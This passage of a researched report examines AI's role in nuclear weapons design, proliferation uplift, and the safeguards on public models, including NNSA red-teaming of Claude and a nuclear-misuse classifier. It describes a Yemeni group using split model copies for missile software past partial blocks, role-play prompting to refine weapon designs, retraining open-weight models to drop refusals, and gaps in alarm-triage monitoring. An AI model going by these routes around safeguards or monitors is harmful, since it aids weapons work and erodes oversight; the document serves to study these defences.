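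A design also needs to leave room for the errors that remain. Design margins are the allowance for conditions worse than expected, and Ahrens and colleagues expected AI to help reduce them before experimental data became available. Smaller margins can save weight and money, but they make an overoptimistic prediction more dangerous.

### Would people notice a mistake?

The laboratories answer such worries by saying that people make the decisions. The Department of Energy says that weapon professionals will remain responsible for the most consequential judgements, and Ahrens and colleagues wrote that adding AI must not make NNSA's tools less trustworthy. They did not say outright that AI proposals would face every check that human ones do. But the law requiring the annual assessment covers every type of weapon in the stockpile, with no exemption for designs produced by AI.

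This is a good reply to the fear that software could put a bad warhead into service by itself, but it is less convincing as evidence that the existing checks are sufficient. Reviewers can ask a human designer what else they tried and why they rejected it, but an agent may have discarded thousands of options, and its written explanation may not match the calculation that determined the result.

People also tend to accept a computer's recommendation too readily and overlook evidence against it, a habit known as automation bias. An engineer who receives five polished options with precise scores may compare them carefully without asking whether the search that produced them was any good. Herbert Lin told Scientific American that many people mistakenly think "AI is an oracle that can tell you truth". He was talking mainly about using AI to evaluate nuclear attacks, but the warning applies to design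 as well. Gary Grider was surprised by how quickly Los Alamos staff came to depend on their model, which is a reason to take the warning seriously, though people can depend on a tool and still check its output.

A person can act as a safeguard only if they know enough to disagree with an AI's design. Someone who was 30 at the last US nuclear test, in 1992, is now about 64, so few working designers can have seen one of their predictions fail in a full-scale explosion. Sandia's director, Laura McGill, told Aerospace Testing International that AI frees staff for "critical, high-value work". That is probably true of staff who already have the expertise. But beginners may acquire it by doing the routine work, as Earl Lawrence of Los Alamos has warned.

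AI might also help train designers. Ahrens and colleagues planned an assistant, tuned on classified data, that would help new designers understand earlier work. Whether it builds designers' expertise or replaces it will depend on how people use it. The laboratories could ask designers to write down their predictions before they see the model's, or add flawed designs to a review and count how many the reviewers catch. The results would be much better evidence of human control than a statement that a person approved the design.

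The department's plan to use AI in certification makes such precautions more important. If similar models both propose a design and help reviewers assess it, they may miss the same flaws, making the review less reliable than it seems.

### Would AI designs bring back nuclear testing?

AI could increase the pressure to test by making unfamiliar designs easier to propose. NNSA is already studying several novel weapon systems with the Defense Department, including better ways to attack deeply buried targets. Williams asked Congress for $499 million for the programme that covers this work. Military commanders may hesitate to rely on a new kind of warhead that nobody has exploded, especially if its designers can't fully explain why the software produced it.

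The Congressional Research Service reports that some analysts feared new warheads in general could "result in demands to resume explosive testing". It also cites a former Trump administration official who argued in 2024 that the United States should test new weapons to stay ahead of China and Russia.

The concern has some technical basis. In 2012 the National Research Council, which advises the US government on science, examined what nuclear powers could achieve with small tests. According to the Hoover Institution's summary, the council found that explosions equivalent to between one and 100 tons of TNT could partially validate design codes and help countries develop low-yield weapons. But it thought the United States, Russia and China probably could not deploy new types of strategic weapons that went beyond their past test experience without several much larger explosions.

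The council wrote before today's AI and supercomputers, so it may have been too pessimistic about what designers can do without tests. AI could reduce the need for testing by recovering more information from old records, choosing more revealing experiments and letting designers examine many more ways a weapon might fail. Designers could also tell it to look for generous margins and stay near proven designs. Used this way, AI would strengthen the methods that have allowed the United States to avoid testing for more than three decades.

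A test would also be only a limited check on AI. One explosion would provide valuable data on one design, but it would not show that a model was reliable across the thousands of others it had evaluated. A country that tested to improve its models would also probably prompt rivals to do the same. Siegfried Hecker, a former director of Los Alamos, argues that renewed testing would help Russia and China catch up with the United States, which has more test data and better computers. AI might strengthen his argument, since new tests would also give rivals better data for training their models.

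The need for a nuclear test probably depends more on what kind of weapon the government asks for than on whether AI helps design it. A lighter or more easily manufactured version of a proven warhead should create little need for a test. The need would be much greater for a strategic weapon unlike any the country has exploded, and AI could make officials more willing to request such a weapon.

### What US policy is now

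So far, the official case for US testing has rested on the claim that rivals are testing, and has had little to do with AI or doubts about US warheads. *President Trump Is Correct About Adversary Nuclear Testing* (Schneider, 2025) defended that claim. According to the Hoover Institution, no US official had argued by early 2026 that the country needed to resume testing for technical reasons.

Officials have been unclear about what President Trump's "equal basis" order of October 30, 2025, means. Energy Secretary Chris Wright said three days later that the planned tests were "not nuclear explosions". In February 2026, however, Under Secretary of State Thomas DiNanno said Trump had been referring to Russian and Chinese tests that produced a nuclear yield. Republic World (2026) reported that DiNanno told a Senate committee in March that the government had not decided what a testing programme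 would look like, and that he did not rule out full-scale underground explosions. Members of Congress raised the subject again at hearings in April and May, according to the Congressional Research Service.

Trump had not carried out the threat by October 9, 2026, when Daryl Kimball of the Arms Control Association said that any attempt would face substantial opposition from Congress and the public. An underground blast in Nevada on September 30 used chemical explosives and was meant to improve the country's ability to detect small nuclear explosions elsewhere, according to NNSA (2026).

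The standing goal is to be able to carry out a nuclear test within 24 to 36 months of the President ordering one. Environmental and safety rules account for more of that time than the engineering does, and the President could waive them by declaring a national emergency. But the current readiness policy, from 2022, calls only for exploding a weapon from the existing stockpile with limited measuring equipment, which would do little to validate a new design from AI.

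## Would AI help a state or group that has no nuclear weapons?

AI would probably save time for a government that already has good scientists and a way to obtain nuclear material. It would help a terrorist group less, because the group would still have to obtain the material and build a weapon with it. Researchers disagree about how much a government would gain, and the public evidence is mostly indirect.

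### The argument for concern

Few people know how to design a nuclear weapon, and most of them work for governments that already have one. AI models can now do some of the work of scientists and engineers, so a state or group without weapon designers could use a model instead. That would lower one of the barriers that have kept the number of nuclear-armed states at nine.

Two scholars of nuclear policy, Allison and Herzog (2025), make the fullest recent case for this view in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation*. They warn that in the worst case the best models could rival "entire weapon design teams within just a few years". Part of their reasoning is that the lack of a market for bomb design gives little protection. Specialised software tends to appear only where there are customers for it, and few customers want help with a bomb. But companies train general models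 to be good at mathematics, coding and science because those skills sell, and some of the same skills are useful in weapons work.

The strength of the argument depends on who wants the help. A government may have thousands of engineers and a decade to work, whereas a terrorist group may have only a few people, who must hide from the police.

### How scarce is design expertise?

In 1964, the laboratory at Livermore began testing whether a country could design a nuclear weapon without secret information. It assigned two physicists who had recently finished their doctorates, and a third joined in 1965. The project was called the Nth Country Experiment, after whichever country might be next to get the bomb. The physicists could use only published literature and unclassified technical support, including time on the laboratory's computers. They had to communicate with the committee overseeing them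 in writing, so that nobody could give away an answer through a facial expression.

According to the National Security Archive (2025), a research group that publishes declassified records, they finished in 1967 after about three years of part-time work. James Frank, an experienced Livermore weapons designer, later told them that their bomb would have made "a pretty impressive bang", on the scale of Hiroshima. A State Department notice described the design as workable.

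Whether the design would have worked is less certain than these remarks suggest. Government censors removed the passages of the final report that would settle the matter (Wellerstein, 2012, *Re-examining the The Nth Country Experiment (1967)*). In the passages that remain, two reviewers wrote that Livermore's own calculations disagreed with the physicists' predictions. The reviewers had used computer codes that the physicists could not see, and they thought the physicists were too confident about the size of the explosion. The historian Alex Wellerstein suspected that the explosion would have been much smaller than the one at Hiroshima.

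Records released since then slightly support the physicists' side, because they show that Frank told officials the experiment had succeeded. But Frank worked for the laboratory that ran it, and the supporting calculations are still secret. The design would probably have produced a nuclear explosion, though perhaps not of the size its designers expected.

A more famous case is weaker evidence. In 1976 John Aristotle Phillips, a student at Princeton University, got an A for a paper on how to design a nuclear bomb. All his sources were public, but according to Time, the assembled paper became a secret document. Phillips and the physicist Freeman Dyson took the story to the press to argue that there were no secrets left. Princeton Alumni Weekly's *Rally 'Round the Cannon* describes months of argument on campus over whether the bomb would work. Nobody built it, and getting a good grade is much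 easier than passing a review by weapons designers.

These episodes suggest that a government able to recruit a few excellent physicists could have produced a plausible first design in the 1960s, without AI and with far less published science than exists today. Design expertise is therefore not very scarce for a country with good universities. Allison and Herzog themselves count roughly ten technologically advanced countries that know how to produce nuclear material but have chosen not to build weapons. These countries have promised not to under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, and they probably aren't held back by a lack of knowledge.

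A terrorist organisation has more expertise to gain from a model than a government does, because it would struggle to recruit highly able physicists, though it might not be able to use that expertise. At one briefing, somebody asked whether any three physicists could have done what the laboratory's three did, and Frank suggested not. The laboratory hired selectively, and he put all three in the top quarter of American physicists with doctorates.

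### What the paper designs left out

A design on paper doesn't prove that the weapon will work. Wellerstein thinks that becoming confident it will work has been the hardest part of weapons design since the Manhattan Project. American and Soviet designers gained that confidence from a long series of nuclear tests, and used the results to correct their equations. A newcomer has no such results, and an AI model trained on public material doesn't have them either.

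How accurately a builder needs to predict a weapon's performance depends on what the weapon is for. A government usually wants one that its own commanders trust and its rivals fear, so it needs to know roughly what the weapon will do. A terrorist group might be satisfied with a much smaller explosion than its designers had hoped for, which would make its task easier in this respect.

The Livermore physicists believed their own design was credible without a test. But they saw no way to design a credible thermonuclear weapon, the more powerful and complex kind, without testing it. AI has not obviously changed that for a newcomer, since even the US laboratories would struggle to vouch for an unfamiliar, untested design.

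The physicists also chose the harder of two approaches, partly because they found it more interesting. The reviewers remarked that a real government might care more about quick results. The experiment may therefore have made the design work look slower than it would be for such a government.

The design needed only three physicists, but an appendix to the Livermore report estimated that producing the nuclear material would take several hundred people. The plants would cost about $60 million to build, in 1960s money, and $10 million a year to run. The appendix called the material the major expense of the weapon. If those proportions are roughly right, an AI model that replaced all three physicists would have removed only a tiny part of the work.

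### What can a model add?

*Revolution or Evolution?* (Bajema and Zarka, 2025), published by the Vienna Center for Disarmament and Non-Proliferation, a research organisation, is the most detailed recent study of what AI could add at each stage. It was done for the US Defense Threat Reduction Agency and draws on a year of interviews and surveys with specialists. Between 20 and 42 people answered each of the main nuclear questions, most of them from the United States and its allies.

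Most of the specialists thought that narrow machine-learning tools could help with simulation and numerical codes if good data were available. They expected less from general models such as ChatGPT, especially for classified or highly specialised designs. Overall, they thought AI would speed up the work of people who already had the expertise but would not turn amateurs into weapons designers.

To benefit from AI, a user has to recognise when its answers are wrong. Several experts said that anyone who needs AI to answer basic technical questions probably can't put the answers into practice. That argument was good in 2025 but has weakened as models have improved. An agent can now run a calculation, detect an implausible result and correct it, which protects an inexperienced user from some mistakes. It doesn't protect anyone from errors that only a physical experiment would reveal.

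Another reason is that the most useful data are secret. But the Livermore physicists worked out a plausible design from published science alone, and a capable enough model might help somebody do the same. Secrecy is a much greater obstacle for a state that wants a compact, efficient or well-proven weapon, because those qualities depend on unpublished experience.

The US programme's own use of AI could also help others indirectly, by making its secrets easier to steal. Bajema and Zarka warn that digitising classified information for AI would create new targets for cyberattack. A rival or newcomer that stole part of the archive the US government plans to digitise could gain more from it than from any public chatbot.

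The study's main text concludes that states with strong technical expertise have the most to gain, but its appendix finds that AI would be of limited use to advanced nuclear states, which have already refined their designs, and could have a greater effect on countries just starting out. These findings are consistent if the main beneficiary is a country with good engineers and modern industry but no experience of nuclear weapons. Such a country could understand and check what a model produced, and would still have plenty to learn from it.

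### Nuclear material is the main obstacle

The strongest objection to the argument for concern is that nuclear material is harder to get than knowledge. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Security Governance* (Case Lackner and Kara, 2025), a second study from the Vienna Center, drew on meetings between AI developers and nuclear security experts, with funding from the Frontier Model Forum, an AI industry body. It concluded that a terrorist group probably couldn't build a modern nuclear weapon but might be able to build a crude one from information that is already public. Access to nuclear material is therefore the main bottleneck for such a group. A chatbot can't supply this material, most of which governments keep behind guards and fortified barriers.

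Bajema and Zarka reach the same conclusion about nuclear weapons in general. With or without AI, a country that wants weapons-usable uranium or plutonium needs large plants, a great deal of money and skilled staff. The known history of secret programmes fits this view. Allison and Herzog count four clear cases that the outside world has uncovered since 1991, in Iraq, Iran, Syria and North Korea, and describe the first three by the facilities that were to produce nuclear material. This suggests that much of the effort went into producing the material, though it is also partly because a reactor is easier to find than a design office.

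This objection supports guarding nuclear material before worrying about chatbots. It doesn't show that help with design is harmless, as a simple example with invented numbers makes clear. Suppose a group has a 1% chance of obtaining the material and, if it succeeds, a 20% chance of making a working device. Its overall chance is:

1% × 20% = 0.2%

If AI doubled the group's chance of making the device work, the overall chance would rise to 0.4%. That is still very small, but it is double the earlier risk of a nuclear explosion in a city. For a government with a 90% chance of obtaining the material, the same help would raise the overall chance from 18% to 36%, a far larger change in absolute terms. AI help with design therefore matters most for those who can already get the material.

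A government can design a weapon while it produces the material, so faster design work doesn't always mean an earlier weapon. If the material takes eight years and the design takes three, cutting the design work to one year saves no time, because the government still has to wait for the material. But if the country already has suitable material from a civilian programme, the same cut could bring the weapon two years closer.

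Some governments put themselves in roughly this position on purpose. In a strategy specialists call *hedging*, a country builds up its nuclear technology for civilian purposes and puts off any decision about weapons. If it later decided to build them, it would already have done much of the slow work. AI could then shorten the remaining steps, including design and assembly, which outsiders find harder to observe than the production of material. This seems to me the most worrying case for horizontal proliferation, and it involves a small number of capable governments.

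AI might also help a state or group get the nuclear material. Specialists in Bajema and Zarka's survey thought it could help a state run its production plants better, though they expected a shortage of data and the complexity of the process to limit the gains. A terrorist group would more plausibly steal the material. The experts Case Lackner and Kara consulted worried that a model could assemble scattered public information about nuclear sites and help an attacker choose a weakly protected one, but the attackers would almost certainly still have to get inside. Some of the experts pointed out that software could search large amounts of data long before the latest models, so they were unsure how much of this help was new.

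### Knowledge that nobody has written down

A state or group with a good design and enough material might still be unable to build a nuclear weapon. In 1995, the sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi argued that designing nuclear weapons also takes tacit knowledge, the skill people acquire through practice and from experienced colleagues. They suggested that if designers stopped passing this knowledge on, nuclear weapons could in a sense be "uninvented", and a later generation would have to rediscover much of it.

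Frank had made a similar point in the 1960s. He thought most technical people would agree that understanding was much harder to transfer than the basic facts that stolen blueprints might convey, though many people believed the secret of the atomic bomb would fit on a few sheets of paper. The National Security Archive adds that design is partly a social activity, in which senior colleagues criticise a proposal and decide whether to believe it. Making the parts also takes a lot of practical skill, which none of the Livermore physicists had to demonstrate.

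The need for tacit knowledge is a more serious obstacle for a terrorist group than for a state. A government can build test facilities, let its engineers fail for several years and keep the ones who learn. A group in hiding has little opportunity to practise, and a single accident could expose it or kill its members. Nine states have acquired the necessary skills, so lacking them delays a determined government rather than stopping it, and AI might shorten that delay.

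### A missile project in Yemen

The best public evidence on this point comes from missile development. *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (Anthropic, September 2026) describes a group in northern Yemen that used Anthropic's Claude models to help develop missiles. The group wanted several kinds of guided weapon, including a long-range ballistic missile, and used Claude mainly to write guidance and control software in place of human programmers. It divided the work among several copies of the model, with one writing code, another doing research and a third checking the code.

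Anthropic's safeguards blocked many of the group's requests, but not all. The group test-fired a guided rocket. The test appears to have failed, since members asked Claude within hours what had gone wrong. Anthropic found no evidence that the group had fielded a working weapon. It banned the accounts, but by then the group had built simulation tools that could run without Claude.

The security writer Bruce Schneier expects more cases like this because AI spreads expertise to more people (*Using AI for Weapons Development*, 2026). One reader of his blog replied that university rocket clubs already build similar control systems, and that a group of second-year students could build one.

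Both could be right. If the reader is right, Claude gave the group little it could not have learned elsewhere, but it may still have saved a lot of labour. A group that can't find or trust enough programmers might value that as much as new knowledge. Claude's effect is hard to judge because the group already had relevant expertise and hardware, and nobody knows how far it would have got without the model. The failed test suggests that Claude's help was not enough to make up for whatever the group lacked.

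The case is relevant to delivery vehicles, since a state that had built a warhead might want AI's help with a missile to carry it. But it is very weak evidence about warheads. Guidance software resembles the software in civilian drones and aircraft, so models have been trained on a great deal of similar code. Engineers can test it in a simulator, launch a rocket, study the failure and launch another. Warhead designers have far less public information to draw on, and a newcomer cannot secretly conduct a series of nuclear tests to find design flaws. A warhead also needs uranium or plutonium, unlike a rocket.

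The rest of Anthropic's disclosure covers seven kinds of misuse, from fraud to biological research, and nuclear weapons are not among them. This is only mildly reassuring, because the company chose the cases as notable examples and can only see what people do with its own models. A government with a secret nuclear programme would have good reason to use a model it could run on its own computers.

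### Could AI agents replace an experienced team?

The group in Yemen used Claude for some of the work an experienced team would do. One copy of the model reviewed the work of another, and after the failed test the group asked Claude to diagnose what went wrong. According to Anthropic, a user in China went further and had Claude play a hostile expert criticising a proposal for an anti-torpedo system, then used the criticism to improve the next draft. This looks like the review by senior colleagues that weapons laboratories depend on.

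Agents probably weaken the tacit-knowledge objection, but mainly for work that people do on computers. They can divide a large project into tasks, keep track of what remains, write software, and suggest why a test went wrong. Much of what experienced engineers know about this work is tacit only because nobody wrote it down, and a model trained on millions of technical documents may be able to reconstruct some of it.

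AI helps much less with skills that depend on handling real materials. Bajema and Zarka argue that AI can suggest a solution to a workshop problem but can't supply the dexterity to carry it out. A team may even need new skills to work well with AI. Bajema and Zarka accept that this could change if AI can control capable robots, or if models match human experts in every field and begin to advance science on their own.

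An AI reviewer also lacks a senior weapons designer's experience. A Livermore veteran may distrust a calculation because a similar one failed in a test decades ago, and a public model was probably not trained on that result. An agent can help a team learn faster from its experiments, but only if the team can carry them out. A state can do many non-nuclear experiments and a terrorist group very few, so agents again help the state more.

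The political scientist Alexander Montgomery suggested in 2025 that governments may struggle to fit new technologies such as AI into their nuclear programmes, as they have in the past when the technology was complex and their institutions were weak. Allison and Herzog, who report his view, reply that AI is different because so many people already use it at work. They compare it to drones in Ukraine, where hobbyists who raced them formed the core of the country's military drone force.

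The reply is convincing about software, since a government could easily find people who are good with AI models. The comparison with drone racers is less helpful for the rest of the programme, because they had spent years practising with real drones and very few people have a hobby that prepares them to make parts for a nuclear weapon.

### How much uplift do researchers expect?

Allison and Herzog expect AI to help the most, at least if it continues to improve quickly. They built a mathematical model of a race between technologies that help a state acquire nuclear weapons in secret and technologies that help others detect it. If the technologies that help proliferators double in capability every three years, the model gives a 16% chance that at least one secret attempt will escape detection within a decade. If they double every seven months, the chance is 33%, or 76% with the added assumption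 that more states will be tempted to try once the odds favour them.

Allison and Herzog make clear that these figures are not forecasts. The figures also cannot show how much AI helps, because the speed of improvement is an assumption in their model. The seven-month figure comes from the recent growth of some general AI capabilities, but an AI model that has become twice as good at programming has not necessarily become twice as useful to someone trying to build a bomb. The jump from 33% to 76% depends on a guess about how governments would behave. Allison and Herzog also put a ceiling on the benefits, agreeing with the sceptics that even a superintelligent design assistant would be limited by physics and the supply of material.

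Bajema and Zarka expect AI to help a little over the next five to ten years, but they give more weight to motives. Most governments and groups don't want a nuclear weapon, and those that do tend to prefer proven methods, so they might ignore an ingenious suggestion from a model even if it were correct. Case Lackner and Kara are less sure how much AI would help and would rather concentrate on protecting nuclear sites, which reduces the danger either way.

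Hardly any recent work argues that AI would give such a state or group no help. Montgomery comes fairly close, as does Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, who has questioned how dangerous a model can be without access to secret nuclear data. The US government takes the possibility of such help seriously enough that NNSA has worked with Anthropic on a tool to flag nuclear misuse, according to ExchangeMonitor's *NNSA teams up with AI company* (2025).

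Much of the disagreement comes from considering different actors at different times. The sceptics are convincing about terrorist groups, because the obstacles they describe are mostly physical and better models have not removed them. They are less convincing about capable governments, because their evidence dates from 2025 and models have since become much better at the long technical projects that a weapons programme involves. Bajema and Zarka themselves warned that their assessment could change quickly. For a country with strong industry and its own nuclear material, a moderate uplift now seems more likely than a small one, mostly by saving time on software, analysis and the delivery vehicle.

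A government could test this more directly by repeating the Nth Country Experiment. It could give several teams of young physicists the same task, let only some teams use AI, and have experienced designers judge the results. The public would probably never see those results. The original participants needed security clearances because any design they produced would be secret as soon as they wrote it down, and most of their report is still classified after nearly sixty years.

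## What keeps public AI models from helping with nuclear weapons?

AI companies choose what a model learns from, train it to refuse some requests, screen conversations with separate software, watch for suspicious accounts and limit who can use the most capable versions. Together these safeguards would probably stop a careless amateur, but they offer much less protection against a patient government. Most of the test results that would show how well they work on nuclear questions are secret.

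Most of the public detail concerns Anthropic, because it built a nuclear safeguard with NNSA and then wrote about it.

### The layers of protection

Developers can first limit a model when they choose its training data. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, the company used public web pages, other public and private datasets, and text written by other models. Its web crawler does not access password-protected pages, and software filters what the crawler collects.

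No developer could filter everything relevant to a bomb out of a model's training data without also removing the physics behind reactors and nuclear medicine. Many models can also search the web, so they may still find documents that were filtered out.

Developers then train the model to refuse harmful requests. This changes how the model responds much more than it changes the information the model has learned, so Anthropic also tests "helpful-only" versions without safeguards. Refusals can also become less reliable from one release to the next. Mythos 5.1 gave undesirable responses to single harmful requests somewhat more often than other recent Claude models.

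A classifier is a separate AI system that sorts conversations into concerning and benign, so it may still catch a harmful conversation when a user has persuaded the model to answer. In October 2024 Anthropic published a plan for using classifiers in stages. Fast classifiers would score each answer as the model wrote it, so that the company could intervene immediately. Slower ones would check the text again afterwards, with an inexpensive model passing anything suspicious to a better one. People would decide the difficult cases.

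Account monitoring can detect a pattern that no single message would show. In September 2026 Anthropic said it had blocked several kinds of misuse, including research that could have led to biological weapons, according to PBS News' *Anthropic says it blocked misuse of its AI* (2026). Monitoring can also come too late, as it did with the missile developers in Yemen. In *Adversaries Using Claude AI To Target Americans And Develop Missiles*, Trevithick (2026) took their case as a sign of what is to come.

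The last layer limits who may use a model. Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 are the same model, but Fable has extra safeguards and is open to anyone, while Anthropic offers Mythos only to people and organisations it has vetted. Anthropic describes vetting programmes for life sciences and cybersecurity, but none for nuclear engineering.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) describes Claude Gov, a version of Claude for government national security work that refuses fewer requests than the public models. Its users need security clearances and must work on approved networks, and Anthropic said it did not monitor what they did. The government therefore has to supervise them itself, as it does with OpenAI's o3 model at Los Alamos.

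Most of these layers work only while the company runs the model. Someone who downloads an open-weight model can switch off the monitoring and retrain the model to stop refusing.

### How NNSA tests Claude

A private company would struggle to check on its own whether its model gives accurate advice on nuclear weapons, because its staff aren't normally allowed to know the right answers. In April 2024 the US National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), where some staff do know them, began "red teaming" Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet, which means trying to make the model misbehave to find its weaknesses. The agency later tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet too, according to Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info*.

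The tests took place in a top-secret computing environment, which Anthropic believed was a first for a leading AI model. In such a setting, testers can ask questions that contain classified information and compare the answers with classified facts.

In October 2024 President Biden formally mandated this kind of testing in a national security memorandum. The memorandum gave the Energy Department, acting mainly through NNSA, 120 days to seek to develop a way to test quickly and systematically whether AI models create or worsen nuclear and radiological risks. The department was to work closely with the National Security Agency and the AI Safety Institute, the government body that then tested advanced models.

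The memorandum called for automated tests, tools for human testers, and facilities that could handle Restricted Data, the legal category that covers secrets of nuclear weapon design. It also asked for technical and legal arrangements to move models into those facilities quickly and securely, including the government's own models, those of private companies, and open-weight models. Including open-weight models was sensible, since a secret weapons programme might choose a model that anyone can download. But the passage on nuclear testing did not require any company to hand over a model.

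Anthropic did not disclose the findings of the pilot tests. It told Axios that it planned to share them with scientific laboratories and other organisations so that they could run their own tests.

### Building the nuclear classifier

After a year of these tests, NNSA and Anthropic began working on a way to detect misuse. NNSA wrote a list of signs that a conversation might be about developing a weapon rather than about nuclear energy, medicine or policy. It kept the list's secrecy level low enough for Anthropic's staff to see it, and they used it to build a classifier, which Anthropic compares to an email spam filter. NNSA probably had to leave the most sensitive signs off the list, so the classifier may be weakest on the most secret subjects.

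NNSA had to protect its secrets and Anthropic had to protect its users' data, so they tested the classifier on invented conversations. FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk* reports that Anthropic generated more than 300 test prompts, some concerning and some benign, from examples that NNSA provided. Anthropic ran them through the classifier, NNSA checked the labels, and the two repeated the process to make the classifier more precise.

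In August 2025, Anthropic reported preliminary results in which the classifier detected 94.8% of the concerning prompts, raised no false alarms on the benign ones, and labelled 96.2% of all prompts correctly. Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* reported that the classifier labelled the remaining 5.2% of harmful conversations as benign.

These figures are enough to work out roughly what the test contained. Since there were no false alarms, all the errors were missed detections. They made up 3.8% of all the prompts and 5.2% of the concerning ones, so the share of prompts that were concerning was about:

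3.8% ÷ 5.2% ≈ 73%

In real traffic, unlike in the test, nearly everyone who asks a chatbot about nuclear subjects has an innocent reason. The test also included few benign prompts, perhaps 80 if there were about 300 in all. A classifier that wrongly flagged nearly 4% of benign conversations would have about a 1 in 20 chance of producing no false alarms in a sample of 80. The result is encouraging, but it doesn't show that false alarms are rare enough for a service with millions of users.

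Anthropic then tried the classifier on a share of real Claude conversations, as an experimental addition to its safeguards. Anthropic said the classifier performed well, although real conversations were "more complex and surprising" than the invented ones. When events in the Middle East put nuclear weapons in the news, the classifier flagged some conversations that were only about the news. A second system, which summarises flagged conversations in groups, correctly labelled these as harmless.

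The classifier also caught deliberately alarming requests from Anthropic's own red teamers, who didn't know it was running. That is a fair test of whether it works outside the laboratory, but it is the only example of a successful catch that Anthropic gave, and the company gave no detection or false alarm rates for real traffic.

### The problem of false alarms

Even a very accurate classifier will mostly raise false alarms if the thing it looks for is rare enough. Suppose that people have 1,000,000 conversations about nuclear subjects with a chatbot and that 10 of them are concerning. Suppose also that the classifier catches 95% of the concerning conversations and wrongly flags 1% of the others. These are assumed figures, since nobody has published real ones. The classifier would produce:

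10 × 95% = 9.5 correct alarms

999,990 × 1% ≈ 10,000 false alarms

Only about one alarm in 1,050 would be real, even though the classifier would classify 99% of conversations correctly. Overall accuracy is a poor measure here, because a classifier that never flagged anything would be right 99.999% of the time.

If a person took five minutes to check each alarm, finding nine or ten conversations would take more than 830 hours, or about five months of full-time work. The reviewer would also need to know enough about weapons to tell a dangerous question from a student's. Most people with that knowledge work for governments, and Anthropic has promised its customers some privacy.

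Boredom would make matters worse, since someone who has dismissed a thousand alarms in a row may well dismiss the next. Similarly, Anthropic employees are often asked to approve commands before a coding agent runs them. Nearly all are harmless, and the *Risk Report* says that this has probably made employees less careful.

A second automated check can greatly reduce the reviewer's work. If it also caught 95% of the concerning conversations and wrongly passed on only 1% of the false alarms, the reviewer would receive about nine real cases and 100 false ones, which would take about nine hours. This works only if the two checks make different mistakes. A second classifier trained on the same examples might misclassify the same news story. Anthropic's summaries helped in the Middle East case because they added context the first check lacked.

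Anthropic already handles a similar number of alarms from the system that monitors its employees' use of Claude for coding. That system looks for misbehaviour by the AI, not for users seeking help with nuclear weapons. In February 2026 it was raising about 10,000 alarms a week. A second model discarded common kinds of false alarm, a third summarised the rest, and a researcher read the summaries and about 20 full transcripts.

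The workload is manageable only because software makes most of the decisions. A person read in full only about one in 500 flagged transcripts. Anthropic had measured how well the first model detected misbehaviour but had not evaluated the model that dismissed alarms. A nuclear monitoring system built the same way could dismiss a real case at that stage without anyone noticing.

The company could also make the classifier less sensitive. That would reduce false alarms, but the classifier would miss more of the concerning conversations. Whatever balance the company chose, closing accounts after a single alarm would be wrong, because in this example it would punish about a thousand innocent people for every guilty one. Several alarms on the same account would be better evidence, though a Cold War historian might also set off several.

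### Is the classifier security theatre?

Heidy Khlaaf, the chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, has a background in nuclear safety and thinks the classifier is largely for show. The institute summarises her view of Anthropic's promise as "both a magic trick and security theater". She argues that a language model is only as good as its training data, so if Claude never had access to nuclear secrets, the classifier has nothing to protect.

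Anthropic's published case for the classifier is that as models become more capable, somebody needs to keep watching whether they can give users dangerous technical knowledge. On this view, it makes sense to have the safeguard in place before the danger is clear.

The best models of 2026 do research-level mathematics, and they can write and run programs to check their calculations. Sceptics also argued in 2025 that language models made too many mathematical mistakes to be trusted with weapons calculations, but that argument is now out of date.

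Khlaaf's point about data has lasted much better, because being good at mathematics doesn't tell a model what happened in a secret nuclear test.

The classifier may still be useful. The Nth Country Experiment suggests that a designer can make a lot of progress with published science. A government could also supply data from its own experiments, and would then need only the model's skill and labour. The classifier is therefore better understood as a way to stop the model from helping with design than as a way to stop it from leaking secrets.

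NNSA can compare Claude's answers with the real secrets, and it still thought a classifier was worth building. This is weak evidence against Khlaaf's view, because an agency responsible for nuclear security would want to guard against even a small risk.

Her criticism is strongest when applied to the publicity. A figure like 96% measures how well software sorted a few hundred invented prompts. It sounds reassuring and makes the company that announces it look responsible, but it doesn't show how much Claude could help a weapons programme. The classifier is probably a sensible and inexpensive precaution, though the public has no way to judge the size of the risk it guards against.

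### Does the partnership continue?

Good relations between Anthropic and the US government led to the classifier, but they did not last. After the Genesis Mission began in late 2025, Anthropic listed the classifier among its past projects with the Energy Department and said it hoped to expand their work together. A few months later, President Trump told federal agencies to phase out the company's technology within six months, after Anthropic refused to let the military use Claude for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance.

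*Trump, Anthropic feud has potential implications for NNSA* (Salem, 2026) reported in March that the Energy Department was reviewing all its contracts with Anthropic and all its uses of the company's technology. The department does not appear to have announced the result, so it is unclear whether NNSA still tests Claude models.

The break was not complete. In June 2026, a US official confirmed that Anthropic's Mythos model had found weaknesses in classified government systems (Associated Press, *Anthropic's Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says*, 2026). The same month, Trump signed an executive order creating a voluntary scheme that lets the government examine the most advanced models for up to a month before release. Tests of models for nuclear risks would fit into this scheme, whether or not Anthropic and NNSA have a separate agreement.

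Anthropic can keep running the classifier without NNSA's help. But people will use models in new ways over time, and the company would have to update the indicators without advice from the NNSA experts who know which questions matter.

No company other than Anthropic seems to have said publicly that it uses the classifier. Anthropic promised to share its approach with the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose other members include Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. A spokesperson told FedScoop that other companies could easily adopt the tool. Those companies may have their own nuclear filters, but if they don't, a user whom Anthropic turns away can try another chatbot.

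### Nuclear risk in the companies' safety frameworks

Leading AI companies publish safety frameworks, which set out the dangerous abilities they test for and what they will do if a model has them. Nuclear weapons have become less prominent in Anthropic's framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy. The 2025 text grouped chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons together in its thresholds. In March 2025 the company added a threshold for models that could substantially help "moderately resourced state programs" develop such weapons.

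In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote the policy, which it describes as voluntary (Anthropic, 2026). The accompanying *Risk Report* covers four priority risks: two involving chemical and biological weapons, one involving sabotage by AI systems, and one involving AI that automates research. The weapons evaluations in the September 2026 *System Card* also cover only chemical and biological weapons. The automated research risk could still cover nuclear weapons indirectly, because Anthropic gives weapons development as an example of a field in which such research might upset the balance of power.

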